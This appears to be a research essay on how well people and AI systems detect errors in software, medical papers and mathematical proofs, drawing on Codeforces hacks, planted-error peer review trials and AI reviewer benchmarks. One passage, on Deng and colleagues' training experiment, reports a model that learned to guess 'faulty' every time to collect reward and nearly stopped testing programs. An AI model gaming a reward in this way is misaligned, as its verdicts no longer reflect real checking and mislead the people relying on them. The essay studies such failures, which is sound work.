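By 2026, AI systems were finding vulnerabilities that people had overlooked for years. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes how its researchers, working with an internal model, found and helped repair a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project that most server firmware is based on. Firmware is the software that starts a server before its operating system loads. The flaw was more than four times as old as the average vulnerability that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied. Anthropic warned that the repair could take months to reach machines already in use.

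A month earlier, an OpenAI model had uncovered a major flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, ranked it among the most consequential security discoveries by AI so far. The problem could affect 70% of websites, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. The same article reports that a two-year-old bug had stumped human developers, but researchers using AI turned it into working attacks in two weeks.

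If developers had already puzzled over the bug, the AI mainly helped demonstrate how dangerous it was. A working attack is very convincing evidence of that danger, but criminals can also use it. Booth (2026), in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*, reported that researchers raced to repair PHP while details leaked online and attempted attacks surged.

People without training can now search for vulnerabilities too. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in an add-on for WordPress, a popular program for building websites, and more than 40,000 sites used the add-on.

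These discoveries confirm that human reviewers missed important flaws, but not that the flaws were hard to see. A vulnerability can last 18 years because experts searched for it and failed, or because nobody with the right knowledge read that part of the code with security in mind. The experiments by Braz and colleagues suggest that the second explanation is often plausible. AI makes it much cheaper to review an entire program for security.

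The reports don't provide a detection rate either. They describe successes, so we can't tell how many other flaws the same searches missed or how many false alarms the researchers discarded.

Making flaws easier to search for should also help against planted ones, though perhaps less, since a saboteur who knows about the new tools can take them into account.

For the flaws already in the code, the benefit could be large. If the chance of discovery doubled, a flaw that would have lasted four years on average would last two. Measured lifetimes might not fall at first, because a better tool also uncovers old flaws, which raises the average age of fixed flaws. This may be one reason Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant fall in the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities after fuzzers were introduced. Fuzzers are programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see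 whether it fails.

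## What do contests that reward people for breaking each other's programs show?

The volunteers who reviewed the vacation program gained nothing extra by finding the flaw. Contestants on Codeforces, a programming competition website, have a stronger reason to look for errors because they gain points for proving a rival's program wrong. They lose points if they try and fail.

Nearly all of these errors are accidental, since a contestant whose program fails earns nothing for it. The contests can therefore show how many accidental errors people catch when they are rewarded for each one and a machine settles every dispute, but not how well people find deliberately hidden errors.

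### How a Codeforces round works

Contestants in a typical round have about two hours to solve five or so problems. For each problem, they write a program that must give the right output quickly enough for every input the problem allows. The site first runs the program on a limited set of tests, called pretests. A contestant whose program fails can correct and resubmit it.

A program that passes the pretests may still be wrong, and the site runs its full tests only after the round ends. Until then, rivals can attack the program. The site divides contestants into rooms, and anyone who has passed the pretests for a problem can lock their own solution, giving up the right to change it. They can then read the solutions to that problem submitted by others in their room. If they see a mistake, they send the site an input on which they expect the program to fail. The site checks that the problem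 allows this input, runs the program on it and compares the result with a reference solution. Contestants call a successful attack a "hack".

The site can check in seconds whether the input breaks the program, so the hacker never has to persuade anyone. In the rounds described below, a successful hack earned 100 points and a failed one lost 50, so a hack was worth trying if it had more than a one-in-three chance of success. For example, a hack with a 40% chance would gain 10 points on average.

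### Round 281

Codeforces Round 281 (Div. 2), held in 2014, was for contestants with lower ratings. A user called kostka counted 1,184 attempted hacks in the round. A solution counts as faulty here if a rival hacked it or it later failed the full tests. Hackers caught 657 of the 2,156 faulty solutions, or about 30%.

| Problem | Successful hacks | Failed hacks | Faulty solutions nobody hacked | Share of faulty solutions caught |
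|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (football) | 18 | 20 | 249 | 7% |
| B (wrestling) | 456 | 178 | 509 | 47% |
| C (basketball) | 161 | 100 | 715 | 18% |
| D (chess) | 22 | 13 | 10 | 69% |
| E (polynomial) | 0 | 1 | 16 | 0% |
| Total | 657 | 312 | 1,499 | 30% |

About two-thirds of the attempts with a clear outcome succeeded, well above the break-even point. The other 215 had no clear outcome, usually because something was wrong with the input.

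On the chess problem, only about 4% of the solutions were faulty, yet 22 of 35 attacks succeeded, so the hackers clearly weren't choosing their targets at random. On the basketball problem, 63% of the solutions were faulty and 62% of the attacks succeeded, so someone with a good input could have done about as well by choosing at random.

Most of the hacks came from the wrestling problem, in which programs had to add up points. Some contestants stored the total in an integer type that can't hold values above about 2.1 billion. An input with three scores of one billion broke their programs. Once a hacker knew about this mistake, they could look for it in every solution in the room and use the same input each time.

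The overall figure of 30% probably understates how well people find errors in programs they read. Hackers could read only the solutions in their own room, and only for problems they had locked. Reading also took time away from solving the next problem. Nobody recorded which solutions each contestant opened, so many of the 1,499 missed ones may never have been read. The figures also count solutions rather than people, and a contestant whose solution was hacked could submit another faulty one if they hadn't locked the problem.

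The full tests also miss errors, which creates a bias in the other direction. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write new tests for 106 problems from AtCoder, a similar site. Of 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted, at least 906 (4.4%) were faulty. If the same share of the accepted solutions in Round 281 were faulty, the hackers' overall detection rate would fall only from 30% to 28%. But on the chess problem, where nearly every solution was accepted, it would fall from 69% to 32%.

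Codeforces later began using contestants' attacks to improve its tests. Its founder, MikeMirzayanov, announced that top-division contestants could keep attacking solutions for a week after a round, and that the site would add each successful input to the problem's tests. He prohibited attacks on solutions with deliberate mistakes.

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21 of 345 faulty Codeforces programs (6%) contained a deliberate trap, perhaps as bait for hackers. The share may be lower across Codeforces as a whole, since the researchers preferred programs that someone had hacked. They described the traps as quite obvious to a human reader, so these cases provide little evidence about skilled hiding.

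### What changed in Round 283

Hackers did far worse in Round 283 (Div. 2). kostka reported the same ratio, called "hackers efficiency", and it was below 4% on every problem. Overall, hackers caught 9 of 404 faulty solutions, or 2%. They failed in 75 of the 84 attempts with a clear outcome and so lost 2,850 points between them.

kostka mainly blamed strong pretests. When the pretests are thorough, they remove the easy errors before any rival sees the program, and hackers have to find the harder ones that remain. A low detection rate can therefore mean that the site's own tests are good.

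That can't be the whole explanation, though. On two of the problems that both divisions worked on, hackers in the stronger division, Div. 1, caught 78 of 240 faulty solutions, about a third, while hackers in the weaker division caught 6 of 305, about 2%.

Skill and time are both likely reasons for this difference. These problems were the first two for the stronger division but the third and fourth for the weaker one, so the weaker contestants would have had less time left in the round to read other people's code. The errors may also have differed, since stronger programmers make different mistakes.

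Across the whole site, about half of the attempts with a clear outcome succeed. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects records of 1,002,339 attempts from 1,647 contests. It reports that 42.1% succeeded and 39.2% failed, while most of the rest used inputs that the problem did not allow. But its count of 393,382 successful attempts is 39.2% of the total, so the paper may have swapped the two percentages. Either way, the success rate among attempts with a clear outcome is close to half.

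Hort and Moonen published 288,617 of the breaking inputs, covering 5,578 problems, so that others could use them to test programs written by AI. The collection doesn't include the faulty solutions that nobody hacked, so we can't calculate a detection rate from it.

### Build It, Break It, Fix It

Codeforces programs are short, and hackers have minutes to read them. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016) describe a slower security contest that they ran three times in 2015, with 116 teams in total. Most contestants had just finished a series of online computer security courses, and they averaged about ten years of programming experience.

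The contest has three phases of about two weeks each. First, teams build a program to a set specification. In one contest they built a tamper-proof log for an art gallery's security system, and in the other two they built software for a cash machine and its bank. Then teams try to break each other's programs, with full access to the code. They must submit a test that demonstrates each flaw, and a computer checks most of these tests.

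Teams earned 25 points for finding an ordinary error, 50 for a crash that corrupted memory, and 100 for a breach of security. The team that had built the program lost the same number. If several teams found the same flaw, they split the points, which gave them a reason to look for flaws that others would miss.

The third phase, in which the builders repair their programs, is partly a way to find out which reports describe the same flaw. If a single repair makes ten failing tests pass, the builders lose points for only one flaw, so they have a reason to show that the reports overlap. In the spring contest, though, builders repaired less than a quarter of the flaws that others had reported, perhaps because many teams were too far behind to win a prize.

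The breakers submitted 24,796 reports in the spring, and the computer rejected 15,314 of them (62%). Unlike Codeforces, the contest had no scoring penalty for a rejected report. The wrong reports did little harm because the computer handled them automatically. If a person had needed five minutes to dismiss each one, the organisers would have spent almost 1,300 hours on them. They ran the contest with one full-time person and two others who helped with judging.

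In the spring, breakers earned most of their points from ordinary errors, even though a security breach was worth four times as many. For the autumn, the organisers cut the number of ordinary errors a team could report in each program from ten to five and chose a task with fewer opportunities for such errors. The points were then more evenly divided, and the computer rejected only a third of the reports. Since the limit and the task changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

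Teams that had also built a working program found about five more security flaws than teams that hadn't. Each extra team member was associated with about one more flaw found. About a quarter of the teams used automated flaw-finding tools, but the tools gave them no significant advantage. Ruef and colleagues suggest that such tools mostly find generic errors such as crashes, whereas many of the flaws in the contest were design mistakes. These results don't prove cause and effect, because the organisers didn't assign teams at random.

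The organisers also didn't know how many flaws the programs contained, so they couldn't compute a detection rate. In *Understanding the how and the why*, Fulton, Votipka and colleagues followed 14 student teams in a later version of the contest, read their code and counted 80 vulnerabilities in the finished programs. Rival teams made 52 distinct breaks and left 19 vulnerabilities unfound, so the detection rate was probably between 65% and 76%.

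That is much better than the 30% in Round 281, but the students had longer to search and knew that their classmates' code was likely to be full of flaws. They also tended to go for the obvious ones, even though the organisers gave larger rewards for flaws that nobody else had found. Whenever a team left out a required security feature that was easy to overlook and no rival exploited the gap, the team's program also had a more obvious problem.

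### Can AI systems break programs?

In early 2025, the best AI models were poor at finding inputs that break faulty programs. Sinha and colleagues gave five of them 324 faulty Codeforces programs, each written for a different problem. The model saw the problem and the program, and had to write a short script that printed a breaking input. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on fewer than 9% of the programs in the main tests. Its rating suggests it could have solved about 48% of the problems from scratch.

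This counts against the view that evaluation is easier than generation. When the researchers also gave o3-mini a correct solution to compare with the faulty one, its success rate barely changed, at 9.3%, so having a correct solution was evidently not enough to locate the mistake.

However, the comparison somewhat disadvantaged the models. The researchers had removed programs that random inputs could break, and they prioritised programs that had passed all the organisers' tests before a person hacked them. On this last group, the two best models succeeded only about 4% of the time.

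Newer models do much better. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a model run the target program and revise its input after a failed attempt. The system broke 65% of the programs with DeepSeek V3.2 and 51% with GPT-5-Mini. Without step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek's success rate fell to 24%. These programs were probably easier targets than those in Sinha and colleagues' study, because they had already failed the site's official tests.

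Later in the year, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Beyond the Verdict*, using 1,046 programs from another site that had passed the standard tests until a person hacked them. The best model tested broke 77% of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67%. Both models had a single attempt and couldn't run code. The programs differ from those in the 2025 study but are of the same difficult kind, so the choice of programs is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 4%.

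We can't conclude from this that AI models are better hackers than people. People on Codeforces had limited time and had to choose which programs to read, while the models were given one program at a time. The harder test also included only programs that a person had broken.

All of those programs were faulty, so a model could also have been right every time by calling each one faulty without reading it. The smallest model that Deng and colleagues tested, Qwen3.6-35B, correctly called 88% of the programs faulty but could break only 11%. They then tested it on a mixed set in which a third of the programs were sound. On the harder part of this set, its verdicts were right 65% of the time, slightly less often than if it had called everything faulty. The best model was right 91% of the time on the same programs and broke 92% of the faulty ones.

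Deng and colleagues then trained the small model to do better, and the result depended on what they rewarded. At first they rewarded only correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could earn most of the reward by guessing "faulty" every time. It almost stopped testing the programs, and its accuracy on new ones stayed below 60%.

They then changed the reward so that a correct verdict of "faulty" earned only 5% of the maximum, while an input that broke the program earned 75%. Training with this reward worked much better than rewarding verdicts, raising the share of faulty programs that the model broke from 41% to 63% with the same tools.

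The researchers also tried a penalty for passing a faulty program as sound. The model became more cautious, but its false alarm rate on the harder programs rose from 23% to 37%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

Finding an input that breaks a program doesn't prove that the finder understood the error. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of the trained model's explanations. The model produced a breaking input 72% of the time when its explanation was correct, and 10% of the time when its explanation was wrong or empty. In those latter cases, the input proves that the program is faulty, but someone who wants to repair it may have to look for the cause again.

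A witness can also be wrong if the system that checks it is faulty. Xie and colleagues examined 729 accepted programs that one of their AI agents had apparently broken, and withdrew 125 of the findings because the programs were right and the reference answers were wrong. All but two of those false alarms came from a single problem.

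## Do peer reviewers notice errors planted in research papers?

A Codeforces contestant who suspects an error in a rival's program can prove it in seconds by running the program. Errors in research papers can rarely be proved so quickly. In peer review, a scientific journal's editor sends a submitted paper to a few experts, who list its weaknesses and advise whether to publish it. These reviewers seldom repeat the study or see its raw data. They look for errors by reading the paper, and when they find one, they can usually give the editor only an argument that it is an error.

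### The BMJ trial

The BMJ, a British medical journal, ran a large experiment to see whether training would help its reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) used three published reports of randomised controlled trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance so that the groups are alike at the start. They changed the titles, removed the authors' names, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each report.

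The 607 reviewers who took part received the papers one at a time, several months apart. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received self-teaching materials, and the rest had no training.

Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%, according to *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008). *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, a 2026 article that describes the experiment, reports that nearly a quarter of reviewers found at most one error.

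In all three papers, the error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, meaning that the researchers had not assigned treatments truly at random. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper pointed this out, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

The reviewers were better at judging whether a paper should be published than at listing its errors. For the second paper, 76% of the untrained reviewers and 84% to 92% of the trained ones recommended rejection, which Schroter and colleagues considered the right advice. An editor may need only one fatal error to reject a paper, though repairing it requires finding them all. But no reviewers saw the papers without the planted errors, so we don't know how many would have rejected those too.

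Training helped a little. On the second paper, the trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 of the nine major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group, so a day's training helped reviewers find about one more error. On the third paper, six months later, the averages were 3.37 and 3.18 against 2.71, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for how well each group did at the start. The gap narrowed because the untrained group improved more than the trained groups, perhaps through practice or because the third paper was easier.

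Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that training "may slightly improve" their ability to detect errors.

Reviewers in the BMJ trial overlooked serious errors, even though nobody was trying to outwit them and the researchers admitted that the finished papers were much worse than anything the BMJ would normally send out for review.

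### Why reviewers may be capable of more

Earlier experiments had given similar results. Schroter and colleagues' 2008 article mentions one in which reviewers missed two-thirds of the major errors and another in which they found about two of eight weaknesses on average.

Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, later described what seems to be the second of these experiments and said that none of the 300 reviewers had spotted more than five of the eight errors. One of the 300 then wrote to Times Higher Education. This reviewer had told the BMJ that the paper had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable, had listed three of the flaws, and had offered to list the rest. The experiment would have recorded at least five errors as missed, even though the reviewer had deliberately stopped at three.

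Schroter and colleagues suspected that some reviewers stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to reject the paper. The reviewers were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study, which may have made some less careful and others more careful. A few looked up the original articles, realised that someone had altered the text, and searched harder.

The reviewers in the BMJ trial also spent little time on each paper, slightly less than two hours according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis. By comparison, the experts who searched Pvote for planted bugs spent about 20 hours on 100 lines of code.

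A reviewer has to do much more than look for errors in those two hours. Editors also want to know whether the work is new, important and clearly written, and they don't always say what their priorities are. In a survey cited by *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review*, 56% of reviewers said they lacked guidance on how to review. *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial* reports a mismatch between the tasks that matter most and those that editors most often request.

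A detection rate of 30% is what a journal gets from busy volunteers given ordinary instructions. The same people might find many more errors if an editor paid them for each one and asked for nothing else, but the BMJ trial didn't test that.

### Positive results get an easier reading

How closely reviewers check a paper also seems to depend on what it concludes. In 2008 and 2009, Emerson and colleagues invented a medical trial and wrote two versions of the paper with identical methods sections. One version reported that the treatments differed in their main result, and the other reported no difference. They randomly assigned one version to each of 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, and 210 returned a review.

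Both versions contained five planted errors, which Science News' *Journal bias* described as subtle mistakes that only a careful, trained reader would find. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors (17%) in the version that reported no difference and 0.41 (8%) in the positive version. They also scored the methods section higher in the positive version, although it was identical in both, and 97% recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80% for the other.

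Reviewers were about half as likely to notice the same error when the result was positive. They may relax when they see a clear, welcome result, or a disappointing result may lead them to look for a mistake that could explain it.

Reviewers' own opinions can have a similar effect. *Publication Prejudices*, an older experiment, also gave reviewers papers with identical procedures but different results, and found that they were strongly biased against results that contradicted their theoretical views. Irving and colleagues worried that belief bias would mislead the judge in a debate, but these experiments suggest that it can also affect whoever is looking for errors.

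The size of the effect is uncertain. Discover describes a later experiment at a 2015 conference that found a smaller bias than most earlier experiments did, possibly because the people involved already knew about the problem.

### Giving reviewers a narrower task

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested whether beginners with a simple, well-defined job could outperform ordinary peer review. They recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial. Each completed an online training module, then used a tool called COBPeer to check whether one real manuscript reported specific information, such as how the trial's investigators assigned treatments and what harms they observed. Chauvin and colleagues asked them to take no more than 30 minutes.

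As part of using the tool, the beginners were also asked to look for a switched outcome. Researchers normally register their main outcome in advance. If they later report a different main outcome, they may have picked it because the result looked better.

Pairs of experienced researchers had assessed the same manuscripts to provide the correct answers. Chauvin and colleagues compared the beginners with the journals' own reviewers, pooling the comments of each manuscript's first-round reviewers.

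| | Usual peer review | Beginners with COBPeer |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting: detection rate | 20% | 86% |
| Incomplete reporting: false alarm rate | 23% | 39% |
| Switched outcome: detection rate | 11% | 61% |
| Switched outcome: false alarm rate | 2% | 23% |

The usual reviewers raised a concern about 20% of the incompletely reported items and 23% of the items that were fine, so an editor could learn essentially nothing from their comments about which items needed work. This is partly because nobody had asked them to check each item, and the researchers counted silence as approval.

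The usual reviewers pointed out only about one in nine switched outcomes. This failure is more telling because anyone can check for a switch by comparing the paper with the public register, and an editor can confirm the mismatch in minutes.

The beginners raised many more false alarms, although some reflect a stricter standard. COBPeer marked an item as incomplete if a single detail was missing, whereas the experts did so only if the gap would seriously hinder someone later using the trial's results. Overall, the beginners classified 6.4 of nine items correctly per manuscript, compared with 5.0 for usual review.

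We can't credit the checklist alone for this improvement, because the beginners also had training and a single task. In Braz and colleagues' code review experiment, a checklist added nothing once reviewers knew to look for security problems. COBPeer may have worked better because it required an answer on every item, so reviewers couldn't forget one.

### AI systems as reviewers

The first AI systems tested on real errors in papers did badly. For a dataset called SPOT, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, including faulty proofs, inconsistent data and duplicated images. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched an acknowledged error.

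That second figure may exaggerate the false alarms, because Son and colleagues counted every report of an unlisted error as wrong. They thought the models were very unlikely to have found real errors that weren't listed. But in *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) suggest that unlisted errors are common. Their checker, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, reported an average of 4.7 errors per paper in 2,500 published AI papers. They examined 316 of these reports themselves and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most of the errors were minor, but the authors and reviewers had missed them all.

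Bianchi and colleagues also planted 90 errors in papers they had written themselves, and the checker found 60% of them. GPT-5 did less well in *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a test with 713 planted errors, each meant to undermine one of a paper's main claims. It located 39.1% of them with ten guesses per paper and 19.2% with three. Bianchi and colleagues included simple slips such as wrong citations, while Xi and colleagues filtered out trivial changes.

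By 2026 the results were much better. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested two systems on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% in a single attempt. The Paper Assistant Tool, which splits a paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%. Comparing these results with o3's 21.1% overstates the improvement since 2025, because that figure covers every type of error in SPOT. On equation and proof errors, o3 had found 62.6% when given four attempts. The newer test also had a more lenient grader, which accepted any equivalent description of an error.

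Three other tests from 2026 used planted errors, and the best systems caught between 70% and 81%:

- Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used papers from eight fields. The best system found 71.6% of the errors, and six models together found 83.3%.
- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93.
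- Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers. The best system found 70.6% in astrophysics, and a different one found 81.1% in machine learning.

Litvak made the errors harder because the models quickly reached the top of the scale on the first set. The score partly depends on when Litvak stopped making them harder, so the similar scores don't mean that AI reviewers catch about three-quarters of errors in general.

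All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements about registering the study in advance and reporting everything that was measured. A deleted sentence can't contradict the rest of the paper, so a reader has to know what the paper should have said to notice that something is missing. COBPeer gave the beginners a list of what a paper should say.

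Instructions made a large difference to AI reviewers, as they had to the programmers in Braz and colleagues' experiment. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the astrophysics papers and a one-sentence request for a referee report. It found 28.8% of the errors. With detailed instructions on what to check, the same model with the same tools found 61.0%. It could write programs to check calculations in both cases, but did so only with the detailed instructions. Even then, it never downloaded the cited papers, and it caught only 27% of the citation errors. A system that had to read the cited papers caught 47%.

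### False alarms from AI reviewers

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but the best system in that test made 512 comments on ten papers, about 51 per paper, and caught seven planted errors. Some of the other comments were probably correct, since the original papers had faults of their own.

Zubeldia and colleagues gave the systems unaltered copies of the papers and had other AI models and automatic checks assess each complaint. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints were clearly false. The system that found 81.1% of the errors in machine learning made 69 complaints about the 15 unaltered papers in that field, and nine (13%) were false. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Of those made by the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

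These percentages are shares of complaints, not of papers. Nine false complaints about 15 papers could be spread over as many as nine of the papers.

Users of these tools have noticed the problem. Google offered its tool to authors before they submitted papers to two computer science conferences, and over 90% of those who answered a survey found it mostly or very helpful. But only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said its comments were mostly or entirely grounded in fact. In a public trial of the system that did best in Nguyen and colleagues' test, false alarms were the most common reason users voted against a comment.

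The AI systems' 70% to 81% isn't directly comparable with the BMJ reviewers' 30%, because the papers, the errors and the instructions were all different. The BMJ reviewers also had a reason to stop after finding three fatal flaws, which didn't apply to the AI systems.

The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added a clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that survey respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors, but also thought them more likely to contain errors and overemphasise minor issues. These are opinions rather than detection rates, since nobody knew how many errors the papers contained.

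Of the reviewers and committee members who responded, 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper. Some of the others may have already known about the problems or thought them too minor to matter, and some may have dismissed a correct objection.

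## How reliably do mathematicians catch flawed proofs?

A referee usually has everything needed to check a mathematical proof, whereas a referee of a medical trial can't repeat the trial. Each step in a proof must follow from earlier steps or from known results, so finding a single wrong step is enough to show that the proof is flawed. If finding errors is easier than hiding them in any field, we would expect that to be true in mathematics.

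Mathematicians seldom put false steps into their proofs on purpose, so nearly all the evidence concerns honest errors. A false step invalidates the proof, but the theorem may still be true, and someone may find another way to prove it.

### Experts judging short proofs

In 2003 Annie and John Selden reported that eight undergraduates, working without help, did no better than chance at telling whether four arguments in number theory were valid proofs. The Seldens thought that research mathematicians, by contrast, agree almost uniformly about whether a proof is valid.

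Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, watched eight mathematicians read purported proofs and then interviewed them. Besides checking the logic line by line, the mathematicians sometimes built a rigorous proof of a doubtful step, reasoned informally, or tried examples.

Testing a claim on examples is quick but can mislead. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so a reader who tried a dozen small values might well believe it always does. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

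A larger experiment found much less agreement than the Seldens expected. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one short argument from undergraduate calculus. The argument derived the integral of 1/x, a standard result, from the formula for other powers of x by letting the power approach −1. Roughly a quarter of the mathematicians called it valid and the rest called it invalid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident in their verdict than those who accepted it.

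One objection was that the argument swaps the order of integrating and taking a limit without justifying the swap, which is valid in this case but not in general. Inglis and colleagues showed an objection of this kind to the people who had accepted the argument, and most of them didn't change their minds.

Those people had heard the finder's case and rejected it, so the disagreement seems to have been at least partly about how much an author may leave out, not just about who had noticed the gap. This makes a detection rate hard to define, because experts have to agree that something is an error before anyone can count who missed it.

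Mathematicians agree much more about more conventional proofs. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. They split over one that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer, but Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that over 98% agreed about the other three. The consensus was that the typical proofs were valid. Experts therefore seem to rarely reject sound, conventional proofs, but this is little evidence of how often they catch a subtle flaw in one. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known errors in proofs, as the BMJ's researchers did in medical papers.

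Mathematicians also judge identical arguments differently depending on who they think wrote them. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* reports this result from interviews with nine mathematicians, who evaluated six arguments supposedly written either by fellow mathematicians or by undergraduates. The difference may be reasonable when a step is missing, since an expert who leaves one out probably knows how to fill it in. But an expert's mistake may also get less scrutiny than a student's.

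Some readers hardly check a published proof. According to *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011), based on interviews with nine mathematicians, one strategy is to rely on the authority of others who have read it. This saves a great deal of time, and it works if those others read the proof carefully. But if they also relied on each other, many readers can end up trusting a proof that very few have checked.

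### Errors that stood for years

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries always have different colours. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years. Kempe's method frees up a colour by recolouring parts of the map, and in one case it does two of these recolourings together. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which the two recolourings interfere with each other, so the proof fails.

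Anyone could follow Kempe's instructions on the map and see them fail, so one drawing was enough to demonstrate a flaw that had taken 11 years to find. Kempe accepted that he had been wrong. The theorem itself was true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer.

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, had a much harder time settling one of his own errors. In a 2014 essay he recalled that he and Mikhail Kapranov had published a theorem in the early 1990s about describing shapes by algebra. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample, but he couldn't point to the faulty step in the original proof, and his own argument was difficult and might have been wrong. Voevodsky remained convinced that the theorem was right until the autumn of 2013, when he found the mistake himself.

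Heawood and Simpson both offered counterexamples, but only Heawood's was easy to check. When a counterexample needs its own long proof, readers have to decide which of two hard arguments is wrong. Even Voevodsky, who co-wrote the proof that Simpson disputed and had every reason to understand it, took 15 years to accept that it was flawed.

Voevodsky also described an error in a paper he wrote in 1993. Other mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars and built on it, but nobody noticed the error until he found it while lecturing on the subject in 1999 and 2000. He replaced the false step with a weaker one that was still strong enough for the applications. He thought people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

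Famous cases like these aren't typical, and many mistakes are never publicly recorded. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, writes that mathematicians are used to mistakes in published work and rarely correct them in public, and that specialists instead pass corrections on to each other. A published error can therefore be well known within a field even though outsiders have no way of learning about it.

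### Proofs that exhausted their referees

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof had about 300 pages of text and relied on large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, assigned 12 referees to it.

After about four years, the head of the panel reported that the panel was 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all the calculations. The panel had run out of energy to continue. The journal published a shortened version in 2005.

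The referees' 99% certainty was an impression that nobody could test against a record of similar cases. Hales wanted more certainty, so he started a project to have a computer verify every step. He and his collaborators finished it in 2014, 16 years after he announced the proof. They found errors in the original text, but none that overturned the result.

Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes took almost as long to settle. He announced it in 2013. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the first version had some problems, which Helfgott believed he had fixed, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. A computer check confirmed the result in November 2026.

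Both proofs were hard to referee because they were long. If each of 300 pages had a broken step, a referee with a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing each one would have about a 26% chance of missing at least one. In reality, most pages are sound. A referee needs to find only one broken step to show that a proof is flawed, but may have to read every page to find it.

### A computer check of 15,000 pages

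In formal proof checking, someone rewrites a proof in a language precise enough for a computer to check each step. Ordinary proofs leave out a lot that an expert can fill in, so the rewriting used to take years. The most popular language among mathematicians is Lean. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes its shared library, Mathlib, as over two million lines of definitions and proofs. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof. A human reader can miss a gap, but whoever formalises the proof has to fill it or find another route.

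This also makes formalisation a way to learn what earlier readers missed. By far the largest such check to date is of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and the classification is a complete list of the simple groups from which all finite groups are built. Its proof covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

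Specialists announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 1983, but it had a problem that took nine years and a further paper of more than 1,000 pages to fix, according to the online magazine Plus. Some of the same specialists have since been writing a new version of the proof. In their *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, last updated in 2022, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues thank 18 people by name for finding errors in that version.

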